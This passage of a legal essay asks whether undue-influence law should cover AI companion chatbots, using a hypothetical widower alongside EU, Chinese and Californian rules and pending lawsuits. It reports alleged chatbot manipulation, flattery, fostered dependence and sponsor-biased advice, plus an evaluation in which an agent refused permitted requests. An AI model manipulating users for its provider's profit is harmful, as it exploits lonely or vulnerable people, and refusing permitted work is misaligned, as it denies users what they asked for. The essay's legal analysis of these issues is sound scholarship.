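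The widower always knew that his companion was software, so he would have learned nothing from these notices. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, observe that users typically know this and still find the relationship meaningful. They distinguish three kinds of rules: those that block harmful content or keep children out, those that address unhealthy relationships, and those that make companies account for their decisions. In their view, existing regimes combine these poorly and do not confront the power that companies gain by controlling intimacy on a large scale. Some newer state laws go a little further. Washington's, for example, covers sycophancy, according to Gluck and Fryc.

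Fraser and colleagues propose a general duty of care for companion providers, not limited to a list of known risks. This would greatly improve the widower's position if he could show that the companion had harmed him. Unlike a duty of loyalty, it would not cover a company that put its own interests first without causing harm.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, comes closer to the law of undue influence. It binds those who supply AI systems and those who use them in their work. It prohibits subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to decisions they would not otherwise have made. It also prohibits exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation with the aim or effect of distorting someone's behaviour.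 Both prohibitions apply only if the system has caused significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5 does not require proof of a relationship of influence, so it could cover a stranger whom a chatbot manipulated in a single conversation. Its requirement of significant harm is harder to meet. Losing half one's savings may well qualify, but an overpriced hotel room would not. The widower's age might count as a vulnerability, but his loneliness might not, because the Act's preamble gives extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as its examples of a social or economic situation. National authorities can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A user can complain to an authority, but the Act gives him no right to get his money back, so he would have to rely on national law for that.

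In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like interactive services that addressed dependence more directly. The draft covered companies offering AI systems to the public that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. It barred these companies from aiming to replace users' social contact, control their psychology or make them dependent. It also barred them from using algorithmic manipulation or emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions, and required them to let users leave a conversation easily. The draft relied on regulators, not lawsuits by users, for enforcement. Its wording on emotional traps fits the widower's complaint better than anything in the New York or California laws.

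### The free-speech objection

American companies may object that the First Amendment protects what their chatbots write. If it does, a law that forbids companion chatbots from expressing affection or recommending upgrades restricts speech based on its content, and such laws rarely survive in court. Winters and colleagues drafted their model text to withstand constitutional challenges because they had seen industry groups sue over other technology laws. The text mostly regulates how companies use data and what they must disclose, and leaves them free to decide what their chatbots talk about.

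Limits on how companies use data can still violate the First Amendment. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing. A ban on using chats to choose advertisements also singles out marketing. Its defenders would argue that people who confide in a chatbot have a much stronger claim to privacy than doctors have over their prescribing habits.

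One judge has considered whether a chatbot's output is speech. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in Florida after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and the companies asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on free-speech grounds. Judge Anne Conway refused in May 2025. She said the companies "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model, the kind of program behind these chatbots) are speech (Brittain, 2025).

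Her ruling is a weak precedent because she made it early in the case. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), so no appeal court reviewed it. Later courts may also reject her reasoning, because a company makes choices about how its model writes and users have their own constitutional interest in receiving information.

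A better reply is that, even if the output is speech, the answer depends on what the law regulates. Fraud often consists entirely of words, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. Rescission is easier still to defend, since a court would not forbid the widower's companion to write anything, but would order the deployer to return money that the widower had not freely decided to pay. A duty of loyalty lies somewhere between the two, because it would penalise advice that the company gave for its own benefit. A general ban on warm or flattering replies would be the hardest of these rules to defend.

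### What claimants have pleaded

Many people are already suing AI companies over relationships that resemble those in the old cases, but they rely on other areas of law. On 3 February 2026 a judge grouped 12 lawsuits against OpenAI as the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The lawyers who requested the grouping alleged that ChatGPT fostered psychological dependence, citing its memory for intimate details, its imitation of human empathy, its flattery, and a constant availability that could replace human relationships. A court could treat each of these as evidence of dominance, but the lawyers used them to argue that the product was defective and that OpenAI had failed to warn people about it.

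Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported in July that there were about two dozen such cases and that claimants' lawyers expected 50 or more.

Some of the allegations closely resemble *Lyon v Home*. Christian Madison's family alleges that ChatGPT became increasingly dominant in her life and convinced her that it was her confidante, her lover and eventually her God. International Business Times UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Told Woman She Had to Die* reports that the family is suing OpenAI for wrongful death and that the company disputes the allegations. In The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini*, a father makes a similar claim against Google, alleging that its chatbot Gemini persuaded his son that he and the chatbot were romantically connected, sent him on missions and dismissed his doubts when he asked whether it was a game.

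Other claimants allege something like a conflict of interest. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2026) alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to imitate human feeling and flatter users to keep them engaged. A lawyer trying to prove disloyalty would start with the same alleged facts.

The insurer Nippon Life brought the dispute that most resembles a case about advice. National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) sets out the allegations. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim against the company. A year later she regretted it, and her former lawyer told her she could not reopen the case. She gave ChatGPT their correspondence and asked whether she was being gaslighted, and it allegedly said she was. She then dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to produce at least 44 court filings, one of which cited a case that does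 not exist.

Dela Torre had independent advice and rejected it, as the trial judge in *Allcard v Skinner* thought Miss Allcard would have done. But the claimant is Nippon Life, not Dela Torre, and it is suing OpenAI for interfering with the settlement, abusing the court process and practising law without a licence. OpenAI also gained little from Dela Torre's decisions.

According to the Daily Journal, a business owner who relied on ChatGPT's legal guidance has sued OpenAI on her own behalf, accusing it of misrepresenting what the model could do, breach of contract and violations of consumer law. Kentucky's attorney general has sued Character.AI, and the suit includes a claim of unjust enrichment, as Kilpatrick's *Kentucky Enforcement Action Against Character .AI* explains. In such a claim, the plaintiff asks a court to take away a benefit the defendant should not keep, which is close to the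 remedy the widower wants. However, the Kentucky suit focuses mainly on deceptive practices and their effect on children.

As of 5 December 2026, there was no known complaint against OpenAI, Character.AI or Google for undue influence, breach of fiduciary duty or abuse of a confidential relationship, and no known ruling on whether such a claim could succeed. Such a complaint may exist among the many that have had little publicity. In the main ruling so far, in the Garcia case, Judge Conway let the claims for wrongful death and deceptive trade practices proceed and dismissed one for intentionally causing emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

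The lawyers' choice of claims is understandable, because most of these families have lost someone and rescission would return only what that person had paid for a subscription. Product liability can compensate a family for a death without requiring proof that the chatbot was anyone's trusted adviser. The cases could still help someone like the widower if they force companies to disclose what they knew about dependent users.

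### Testing whether a system is loyal

A single answer rarely reveals disloyalty, so a court or regulator would need a way to test for it. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, tries to make loyalty measurable by writing it into a contract. In April 2026 he surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and found that none accepted a duty of loyalty. Companies that sell software to law firms often do agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, because otherwise the firm might lose the legal protection for its clients' secrets. Greenwood infers that the AI companies chose to leave the duty out of their consumer terms. A company that signed his contract would also be giving the undertaking that the English court looked for in *Hopcraft*.

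The contract commits the provider to duties such as loyalty, care and disclosure. A separate file records what the user has authorised, including spending limits and approved sellers. Greenwood gave these instructions to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and tested it in 47 invented scenarios, 40 about consumers and seven about businesses. Seven rule-based programs checked specific conduct, such as whether the agent let the user confirm a purchase and whether a seller's payment influenced its choice. Another AI model then judged whether the agent had responded, overall, as a fiduciary should.

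The agent passed every applicable rule-based check and offered the required chance to confirm in all 47 scenarios. The AI judge was stricter, passing 33 of the 40 consumer responses (82.5%) and all seven business responses.

The interesting failures that Greenwood describes were refusals, in which the agent declined a request it had permission to carry out because of doubts about its authority. Such refusals are a nuisance to the user, but they don't put anyone else's interests first, so the gap should not be read as hidden disloyalty. The gap exists partly because a program can easily detect a request for confirmation, while judging a whole response takes discretion. The judge may also have made mistakes, and Greenwood has not yet measured how much the judge's verdicts vary between runs.

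The check for conflicts of interest, the most relevant to loyalty, applied to only three scenarios. The agent passed all three, but an agent that sided with the sponsor half the time would still do so one time in eight. The standard is also fairly lenient. Greenwood defines loyalty in practice as making no recommendation influenced by a seller's payment "without disclosure", so an agent could recommend a sponsor's product as long as it mentioned the commission. The shopping experiments described earlier suggest that such a disclosure would not protect people much.

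Greenwood also told his model to be loyal, whereas *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* told its models to favour sponsors, and they did. How a model treats a customer therefore seems to depend heavily on the company's instructions, which the customer normally cannot see. A good score for the developer's model is weak evidence of how the widower's companion will behave. An auditor would have to test the finished product with the deployer's instructions in place.

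An auditor could do this by sending the product the same request many times and changing only which seller is paying. If the assistant recommends a different planning service when the sponsor changes, the payment is influencing the advice. The auditor would not need to decide which service was best for the woman, and so would avoid the hardest part of defining a user's interests.

This test would not work for the widower's companion, because the deployer is always the one that profits. An auditor could instead write pairs of conversations that differ only in how lonely the user sounds, and count how often the companion mentions a paid feature in each. A large difference would be good evidence that the companion promotes paid features more to lonely people, even if nobody at the company intended it. The conversations would have to be long enough for attachment to develop, and the auditor would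 need permission to run thousands of them, which few outsiders could get without the deployer's cooperation or a regulator's order.

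## Whether to presume undue influence when an AI provider gains

No court seems to have decided whether a payment to an AI provider raises the presumption of undue influence, and the answer would depend a good deal on the payment. Suppose the widower is better off than before, with £100,000 in savings, and keeps his companion for three years. He pays a £20 monthly subscription and spends £30,000 on virtual gifts for the companion, such as on-screen bouquets. On its recommendation he buys a reclining chair for £3,800, and nobody tells him that the seller pays the provider for each sale. He dies and leaves the provider £60,000 in his will. His son, the executor, wants to undo all four transfers.

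If the son can prove a relationship of influence, he must still show that each lifetime transfer calls for explanation. A different rule applies to the will.

### The subscription, the gifts, the chair and the will

The subscription does not call for explanation, because every customer pays the same £20 a month and the widower received the service. If the companion pleaded with the widower each time he tried to cancel, his son could try to prove an abuse of trust without relying on the presumption. But the subscription cost only £720 over three years, and proving the abuse would cost the son far more.

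The widower's virtual gifts add up to much more, because he bought 1,500 of them at £20 each, or more than one a day. Any single bouquet is as unremarkable as a birthday present, so a court that examined each purchase separately would find none that called for explanation. It should consider them together, because they came from the same relationship and took almost a third of his savings in total.

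The provider would reply that he bought these things at listed prices and enjoyed them, and that other men spend as much on boats. It could support this by showing that he had always spent freely on hobbies or often ignored the companion's hints. Showing that £30,000 is normal among its most devoted customers would prove little, since they may depend on their companions as much as he did. If he made most of the purchases just after the companion said it felt neglected, the provider would need a much more convincing explanation.

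The chair is harder to classify. If it was comfortable, fairly priced and good for his back, the purchase itself looks ordinary, and the son is suspicious only because of the hidden payment. Lord Nicholls noted in the House of Lords that a claimant need not prove disadvantage to establish undue influence, so a fair price does not rule it out. A court could reasonably ask for an explanation if the commission was a large part of the price, or if the companion passed over a similar chair that cost less. The provider could answer that its system had recommended the same chair before the seller began paying, or that the system had no information about sponsors when it chose. If the provider proved either, the sale should probably stand, and the son would do better to pursue the commission.

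The bequest is the largest of the four transfers and, in England, the easiest for the provider to defend. The son currently has to prove coercion. Under the Law Commission's 2025 proposal, he would only have to show reasonable grounds for suspicion. A legacy to a software company from a man with a living son, after three years of nightly conversation, would partly meet that test. If the companion had also raised the subject, supplied the company's registered name and advised the man not to tell his son, the grounds would be much stronger and the burden would pass to the provider.

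However, the proposal would not change what counts as undue influence over a will, as the Canadian law firm Hull & Hull explains in *Law Commission Recommends Reversing the Onus of Proof for Undue Influence* (2025). The draft clause still describes a person overpowering the testator's volition "without convincing the testator's judgment". The provider could therefore defend the legacy by proving that the companion convinced him. With a transcript of patient, affectionate persuasion, the provider might lose the £30,000 of gifts but keep the £60,000 legacy. The proposal would help the son most if the conversations were missing or clearly coercive.

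There is good reason to tolerate persuasion from a daughter who hopes to inherit, because families talk about wills and a parent may want to hear her view. It is much harder to justify letting a company use its own product to persuade customers to leave it money.

### Should AI companionship be a listed relationship?

So far, the son has had to prove that his father depended on the companion. If AI companionship joined the relationships in which courts irrebuttably presume influence, such as solicitor and client, he would no longer have to prove this. The subscription would still be safe, because courts presume undue influence only when a transaction calls for explanation, and the subscription does not.

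The list covers relationships in which one party is dependent and does not normally make large gifts to the other. AI companionship easily meets the second condition, because customers do not normally give a software company large sums beyond its fee.

Only some users are dependent, however. Warmer models raised people's reliance only slightly in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, and Sharma and colleagues rarely found severe signs of deference. Many solicitors' clients are not dependent either, and courts presume influence even over a hard-headed property developer, but all of these clients have gone to a solicitor for help with matters they cannot easily judge for themselves. People open a companion app to flirt, practise French or pass the time on a train, so a judge can infer little from the product's name about whether they rely on it.

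A listed category would also be hard to define. Limiting it to products sold as companions would leave out the general assistants that most people use when they turn to AI for company, but extending it to every assistant would include even someone asking for a soup recipe.

The provider could argue that a romantic companion is more like a spouse. Courts do not automatically presume undue influence between spouses because affection makes large gifts ordinary, although judges have long known that a husband can exploit his wife's confidence, as Owen Dixon wrote in the Australian case *Yerkey v Jones* (1939). The widower may have called the companion his wife, and love is an ordinary motive for buying flowers every day.

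Under this argument, a court would take the widower's feelings seriously, as it should. But affection only partly explains why large gifts between spouses are ordinary. Spouses also usually share their fortunes, and the widower had no share in the provider's revenue. A wife gives to the person she loves, whereas his money went to a company he probably never thought about. His position is closer to that of Mrs Lyon, who loved her dead husband but paid Daniel Home.

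The provider might point out that people also give generously to churches and favourite singers, who do not share their income with the givers. The widower may have been that sort of giver, and the provider should be able to prove it, but that possibility does not make £30,000 of virtual bouquets as ordinary as a wife's support for the family business.

Courts may suspect a gift between spouses, even in a real marriage, if the relationship began with paid care. Section 21380 of California's Probate Code covers carers who marry or move in with a dependent adult while looking after them, or within 90 days afterwards. If the carer receives a gift less than six months into the marriage or cohabitation, courts presume that it resulted from fraud or undue influence. *Toward a New Generation of "Caregiver Statutes"* (McWilliam, 2024) describes a related case, *Estate of Cline* (2020). A woman befriended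 a man 26 years her senior, cared for him as his health failed and became his lover. His will left everything to his daughter, but the woman arranged for a lawyer to change it so that she would inherit his whole estate. The court treated her as a carer despite the romance, and she could not rebut the presumption.

The spousal comparison therefore fails, but the evidence of dependence is still too weak to add AI companionship to the list. British Columbia's law on wills offers a compromise. Under section 52 of the Wills, Estates and Succession Act, quoted by the Law Society of British Columbia (2012), a challenger must show that someone was in a position where "the potential for dependence or domination" was present. Anyone defending the gift must then disprove undue influence.

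A similar rule for payments to AI providers would spare the son from proving what his father was thinking. He could instead show that the companion talked to his father daily for months, remembered his confidences and advised him about money. The provider could answer that the father mocked the companion's advice and bought the bouquets for fun, unless the presumption of influence were irrebuttable.

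### Carers and drafters

In 1992 the Los Angeles Times reported that James Gunderson, a lawyer, had obtained millions from elderly clients by writing himself into their estate plans. Within a year, California adopted a presumption against gifts to the person who drafts the document, and in 1997 it extended the presumption to carers. According to the California Law Revision Commission's *Donative Transfer Restrictions* (2008), lawyers had warned that practical nurses were exploiting elderly people with dementia.

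The rule is now stricter for the drafter than for a carer. A carer can rebut the presumption with clear and convincing evidence, which is a higher standard than more likely than not. For the drafter the presumption is conclusive, so the gift fails whatever the evidence. A beneficiary who tries and fails to rebut the presumption must also pay all the costs of the case, including the other side's legal fees.

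The California Law Revision Commission gave three reasons for suspecting gifts to carers. A carer spends long hours alone with the person and so has the opportunity to influence them. The person depends on the carer and may also be ill or confused. And a large gift to a paid employee, unlike one to a friend or relative, looks unnatural.

An AI companion has even more opportunity than a carer to exert influence, because it is available at any hour. The widower's vulnerability would depend on his circumstances, but a large gift to a company he was already paying for the service is at least as unnatural as a gift to a nurse.

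The Commission considered the unnaturalness of a gift critical in deciding which carers to cover. It cited a 1998 study in which relatives were responsible for more than 85% of confirmed cases of financial abuse of older people, compared with 1.7% for people paid to provide services at home. It still kept the exemption for relatives, because people normally leave money to their families. Legislators could therefore adopt a presumption against AI providers without first showing that they exploit people more often than relatives do. A fair criticism of California's presumption is that it falls mainly on people who are seldom responsible for the abuse. McWilliam thinks family carers should also face a presumption, but one that is easier to rebut.

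California's existing rule for carers probably would not cover the widower. Companionship alone counts as a service under the statute, according to the law firm Keystone Law, but section 21362 of the Probate Code is about services that people receive because they are dependent, and the provider sells its companion to anyone. Section 21366 also defines a dependent adult narrowly. A person over 65 must be unable to meet basic needs such as food and shelter, or have a mental impairment that makes it difficult to manage money or resist undue influence, so a lonely man who cooks his own meals and does his own accounts does not qualify.

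The Commission recommended a narrow definition because the earlier one covered everyone with a disability, including many who managed their own affairs well. A presumption that protected all lonely people would be too broad for the same reason. A better rule would depend on the person's relationship with the companion.

The rule is also limited to gifts made in a will, trust, deed or similar document. In California it might apply to the bequest if the widower were frail enough, but it would hardly apply to bouquets bought in an app. According to McWilliam, Illinois's statute applies only to transfers that take effect on death, while Nevada's covers any transfer for less than fair market value. A court applying a rule like Nevada's would have to value a picture of roses that costs the provider almost nothing to display and that no one else sells.

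The presumption against drafters suits AI better. Suppose the widower asks the companion to write his will, and the will leaves £60,000 to the provider. If a California court treats the provider as the drafter, the gift fails. The son does not have to prove that his father was dependent, and nobody has to decide whether software can take advantage of anyone. The provider can easily comply by preventing its systems from drafting gifts to the company. This seems to be the statutory model most worth copying.

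A drafting rule should apply only if the system suggested the gift or chose its terms. If the widower had typed the clause himself and asked only for a spelling check, the provider would have done little more than the maker of a word processor.

An AI provider could also use the statute's exemption for gifts to public bodies and tax-exempt charities (California Probate Code, section 21382). The companion could suggest a legacy to a charity that controls the provider or shares its name. If legislators adapt the statute for AI providers, they should remove the exemption for charities connected with the provider.

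### What happened in California's courts

In *The New Undue Influence*, a podcast from the American College of Trust and Estate Counsel (ACTEC), the law professors David Horton and Reid Weisbord describe their study of what California's newer laws on undue influence have achieved. They examined 6,817 probate and trust cases and found 175 disputes about undue influence. In 100 of them, the challenger relied on at least one of the newer laws, which include the presumptions against carers and drafters, a civil claim for abuse of an older person, and double damages for undue influence in bad faith.

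Only nine disputes reached a verdict. The alleged influencer won all eight that a judge decided without a jury. The challenger won the ninth, according to a review of the study on the legal scholarship site Jotwell. No challenger in the sample recovered the enhanced damages.

The settlements were more favourable to challengers. Of the 175 disputes, 121 settled, and Horton and Weisbord could find the terms of 57 because California requires judges to approve most settlements of this kind. On average, challengers who relied only on the traditional law received 31.5% of what they would have won from a complete victory, while those who also used the newer laws received 51.9%.

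The newer laws plausibly strengthened the challengers' bargaining position, but the study cannot prove it. Challengers could use the presumption only if the facts fitted it, and someone whose opponent was a paid carer may have had a better case even without it. The comparison also combines the presumptions with the other new claims and remedies, so it does not show how much a presumption alone would add, which is what matters for the widower's son.

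Horton and Weisbord also found no sign that relatives did better than other challengers. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who fears that courts would use a presumption to favour a conventional heir over an unconventional companion, but there were so few verdicts that the finding mostly reflects what the parties agreed to.

If a presumption against AI providers worked in a similar way, it would mostly affect settlements. A carer usually faces one family, but a provider might face thousands of customers with similar complaints, and it could pay the most persistent customers on condition that they keep quiet. A judge might see the terms when a dispute over a will is settled, but customers would usually settle claims about purchases in private. A legislature that adopted the presumption should therefore also require providers to report these claims to a regulator.

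### A warning, a second chatbot or a lawyer

Suppose that before each purchase the app showed the widower how much he had spent that year and what share of his savings that was, then asked him to confirm. Such a warning would have helped Mr Pritler in *Hammond v Osborn*, who did not know how much he was giving away. But a person can understand a gift without making it freely, and the companion could talk the widower out of his doubts a minute later.

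A pause would be better evidence that he chose freely. If the app suspended both the purchase and the companion for a week, he would decide while he was away from its influence, as Henry Morley sometimes was when Loughnan travelled. The companion would have to come back whatever he decided, because otherwise he might pay just to see it again.

California sets a demanding standard for advice. Under section 21384 of the Probate Code, the presumption does not apply to a gift if an independent attorney explains its consequences to the giver, including the effect on heirs, with no beneficiary present. The attorney must also try to find out whether the gift results from fraud or undue influence, and then sign a certificate. Under section 21370, an independent attorney has no legal, business, financial, professional or personal relationship with the beneficiary. The Code also bars attorneys from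 certifying documents they drafted themselves, except for gifts to carers.

A second chatbot from the same provider would not be independent under this definition, even if it were an attorney. A chatbot from another company has no such tie, but it might still be a poor adviser. If it agreed with people as readily as ChatGPT did in the lottery experiment, it would probably praise the widower's generosity. It would also have only the information he chose to give it. And if it ran on the same model as the companion, he might in effect be getting the companion's advice again.

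English judges have no fixed list of acceptable advisers, so they could give some weight to advice from a well-designed chatbot. The chatbot would need accurate information about the customer's finances, access to the conversations in which the gift came up, and instructions to question the gift. The most useful evidence would be how often customers changed their minds about giving after talking to it. If 99% of them went ahead, the advice would look like the charade that the wives' lawyers complained of in *Etridge*.

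The widower's lawyer may use the provider's model too. Read literally, California's definition of an independent attorney would disqualify anyone whose firm pays the provider for software, because that is a business relationship with the beneficiary. This seems too strict, since a few companies supply the models that much of the legal profession uses. A better test is whether the lawyer formed her own view. Her advice was independent if she used the model to check a tax rule and then spent an hour asking him why he wanted to make the gift, but not if she pasted in his question and forwarded the answer.

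The widower's lawyer should also make sure that the companion is not listening. Mint reports that in *Griffiths v Griffiths*, decided on 26 November 2026, the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld a decision to set aside a will that a man had made at 99. The will left almost everything to one of his two sons, who controlled his bank accounts, drove him to the solicitor's office and stayed for the meeting. The widower could bring the companion to a meeting on his phone, or ask it afterwards whether the lawyer was right. She should ask him to switch off his phone, and should leave some days between the advice and the signature, when she could ask him what the companion had said in the meantime.

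Independent advice is practical only above some threshold, because nobody will hire a lawyer to approve a £20 bouquet. Critics of the American statutes already complain about the cost. McWilliam cites an estimate that people contest only 0.5% to 3% of American wills, which suggests that much of this advice is unnecessary, but he answers that many victims of undue influence probably go unnoticed. The thresholds he reports include $3,000 in Nevada, $20,000 in Illinois and 5% of the person's assets in Missouri. A percentage reflects the harm to the giver more accurately, but a provider does not normally know what its customers own. It knows what they have paid, so a threshold based on total spending over a year would be easier to apply.

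### Who should have to explain the conversations

Undue influence usually happens in private and leaves no record, but in the widower's case a complete transcript may exist. The provider could argue that a judge should read it rather than presume undue influence.

This view has considerable merit. The provider should win if the transcript shows that the companion kept telling the widower to save his money and phone his son. If the transcript instead shows the companion threatening to leave him unless he paid, the son hardly needs a presumption to prove undue influence.

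Many transcripts would be less clear. Suppose the companion mentions a new bouquet, and the widower writes, "You're right, I'll get it." He may have liked the bouquet, or he may have stopped refusing anything the companion suggested. The transcript also does not show why the companion mentioned the bouquet that evening. The reason may be in the provider's instructions to the companion, or in tests of which phrases led customers to buy. The son could use an AI system to search three years of conversations, but he cannot search the provider's internal documents unless a court orders disclosure.

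There is a stronger case for requiring an explanation from an AI provider than from most defendants. The Law Commission would put the burden on the person accused of undue influence because that person is most able to describe how the testator made the will. A carer can offer only her own memory, which naturally favours her, whereas a provider has a record made at the time and engineers who can examine the system. In *Griffiths*, the appeal court found that the favoured son's explanation for the new will lacked enough independent corroboration. A complete set of conversations could provide such corroboration if someone other than the provider could check that nothing was missing.

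Asking the provider for an explanation is a smaller step than making it disprove undue influence. If the judge found the evidence evenly balanced, the son would lose under the ordinary English presumption, but the provider would lose under a rule like British Columbia's. The ordinary presumption seems sufficient when the provider has handed over the conversations and the relevant internal documents, because it then has little left to hide. If it has withheld or destroyed them, there is a good case for putting the burden of proof on it.

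An AI provider should be able to rebut the presumption with a lower standard of proof than California sets for carers. California's statute still requires clear and convincing evidence from them, although the California Law Revision Commission recommended the ordinary civil standard in 2008. The Commission argued that the easier a presumption is to raise, the easier it should be to rebut. That argument applies well to AI providers if a customer could raise the presumption from the length and intimacy of the conversations, which would be fairly easy to show.

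A rule that punished missing records could encourage providers to keep everything their customers say. The widower might have preferred an app that deleted his conversations each month. If he chose deletion himself, the court should not hold the missing records against the provider. But if the provider began deleting conversations after relatives complained, the court could treat the gap as Mr Justice Wright treated Loughnan's torn counterfoils. Some companions keep their conversations only on the customer's device, so the son might have the transcript when the provider did not. He should then have to prove what the companion said, and the provider should have to explain how it had designed the companion to sell.

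Using the conversations as evidence raises another privacy problem. Cozen O'Connor's *A Caution About Using AI Tools During Estate Planning* (2026) describes *United States v. Heppner*, in which a federal judge ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect documents a client had created with a public AI tool, even though he later gave them to his lawyers. In the firm's example, a parent asks a chatbot whether she can leave more to her daughter than to her son without being sued, then emails the answer to the daughter. The son might later use the exchange to argue undue influence.

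The widower's son could probably obtain his father's conversations in a similar way, including whatever his father had said about him. A judge could limit this intrusion by ordering the disclosure of only the conversations about money or the will and those from the days around each large purchase. The judge should also let the son ask for more if those conversations suggested that the companion had discouraged his father from phoning him.

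## Whether to presume undue influence in other decisions shaped by AI advice

AI providers gain nothing directly from most of the decisions people make on their systems' advice. Suppose the widower's AI companion sells him nothing beyond his subscription. Over one winter, he follows its advice to cut his son out of his will in favour of a niece, sell his £300,000 house to a young couple for £255,000, resign from a part-time job at a garden centre, and refuse a heart operation.

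A claim of undue influence could still succeed even though the provider gained nothing, but the fact that most often makes a court suspicious is missing. Somebody else, who may never have heard of the companion, also now has whatever the widower gave up.

### What a court could still undo

The widower can make another will while he is alive and has mental capacity. After his death, his son would have to prove coercion under the current English rule. If the son succeeded, an earlier will or the rules for people who die without a will would apply. The niece gave nothing in return for her legacy, so a court would not need to protect her as it would a buyer.

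A court could order the couple to return the house. But they paid for it, and they may have sold their own home to do so. The widower's best chance was before the parties exchanged contracts, when he could have withdrawn for any reason.

Rescission is poorly suited to his resignation. The garden centre received no property from him that it could hand back. In England, an employee who has clearly resigned generally needs the employer's consent to withdraw the resignation, unless he spoke in the heat of the moment and the employer should have realised that he did not mean it. If the garden centre has already hired a replacement, reinstating him might mean dismissing her. He mostly wants his lost wages, and rescission does not provide compensation.

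In *Re T (Adult: Refusal of Treatment)* (1992), a pregnant woman injured in a car accident refused a blood transfusion after spending time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. When her condition became critical, the Court of Appeal held that doctors could lawfully give her blood. The judges took account of her mother's influence, her weakened state and the misleading reassurance she had received about alternatives to transfusion. Her mother had no financial interest in the refusal, and the judges asked whether the decision was really the patient's own.

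A doctor could ask the same question about a widower who reads his reasons for refusing heart surgery from a phone, and could talk to him with the phone switched off. But once his heart has failed because he didn't have the operation, a court can't undo the harm by setting aside his refusal.

### A buyer or bank that knew nothing

The couple who bought the house would rely on the traditional rule that a party to a contract does not have to check whether someone else has unduly influenced the other party. The House of Lords made an exception for some lenders in *Barclays Bank plc v O'Brien* (1993), a case the UK Supreme Court later summarised in *Waller-Edwards*. The bank was lending to a company in which Mr O'Brien had an interest and his wife did not. She signed a second mortgage over their home without reading it, because he had told her, falsely, that it covered only £60,000 and would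 last three weeks. When the company's overdraft passed £154,000, the bank tried to enforce the mortgage in full, but could enforce it against her only up to £60,000.

Lord Browne-Wilkinson reasoned that the bank could see the risk. On its face, the transaction brought the wife no financial advantage, and transactions of that kind carried a substantial risk that the husband had wronged his wife to get her signature. These facts put the bank "on inquiry". If it then failed to take reasonable steps to satisfy itself that the wife had properly agreed, the court would treat it as having notice of her rights.

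Lord Nicholls acknowledged in *Etridge* that "on inquiry" is a misleading phrase, because the bank does not have to investigate anything. He thought it neither desirable nor practicable for banks to find out what passed between husband and wife at home, and expected the questions to outrage many wives. The House of Lords instead set out steps that make the wife less likely to sign under a misapprehension. The bank must write to her directly and ask her to choose a solicitor, who may be her husband's. It must explain that it wants the solicitor's written confirmation so that she cannot later dispute the transaction. It must also send the solicitor the relevant information about her husband's debts, and tell the solicitor of any reason to suspect that she is not acting freely.

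The solicitor meets the wife without her husband, explains that she could lose her home and makes clear that the decision is hers. The solicitor cannot veto a decision he thinks unwise, but he should stop acting for her if it is glaringly obvious that she is being grievously wronged.

The House of Lords applied this rule whenever someone guarantees another person's debt and the relationship between them is not commercial. It approved a case in which a junior employee had guaranteed her employer's overdraft without limit and charged her flat as security. *Waller-Edwards* extended the rule to loans that are only partly for one borrower's benefit. The bank knew that £39,500 of its loan to Catherine Waller-Edwards and the builder would pay off his car loan and credit card. Three lower courts thought this share, just over a tenth, did not put the bank on inquiry. The Supreme Court disagreed and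 held that any amount that was more than trivial was enough, because it wanted a rule that bank staff could apply without judging each case.

Banks can follow such a rule because they can see the warning sign in the transaction, where one person takes on another's debt for nothing in return. AI advice leaves no comparable sign in a sale, so the couple buying the widower's house see only a seller and a price. If he mentions that he asked an AI system about the sale, they learn very little, because so many people are willing to do the same. *Three-quarters of UK adults would let AI handle financial tasks* (Ingham, 2026) reports a survey by the research company Attest in which about three in four adults were willing to let AI handle some financial tasks, though few would let it move their savings or trade investments.

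A sign that applies to so many customers cannot be used to identify those at risk. The Supreme Court gave a similar reason for not requiring extra steps when couples borrow jointly. Some of those loans also result from abuse, but the risk is lower, and most couples would pay for protection they did not need.

*O'Brien* is also hard to apply at all, because an AI companion has no debts for the widower to guarantee. Judges could extend it, since Lord Nicholls called the idea of being put on inquiry "the parent of a principle of general application". But he was discussing banks and other creditors, which, unlike a young couple buying a house, have standard forms and staff to process them.

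The buyers should still lose the protection that ignorance gives them if they learn enough about the companion's part in the sale. Suppose the widower emails them to say that he does not want to move and knows the price is far too low, but his companion will be hurt if he backs out. They can hardly keep a bargain £45,000 below the market price by saying they had no reason to suspect anything. The Supreme Court calls such facts "red flags" and expects banks to act on them even where the standard rule would not require it.

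A bank could reasonably do a little more than a private buyer. If the widower were borrowing against his home, the bank could, at almost no cost to itself, ask who had advised him and recommend that he see a solicitor. It should not have to certify that he was free of his companion's influence, for the same reason that it does not have to certify that a wife is free of her husband's.

### Wills written with AI

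In a survey of 2,000 UK adults for the National Will Register's National Wills Report 2026, just over half were happy for AI to play some part in writing their will. Most wanted a professional to check the result, but about one in ten would leave the whole process to AI (figures cited in Buckles Law, *AI-Written Wills And The Inheritance Disputes They Can Leave Behind*, 2026).

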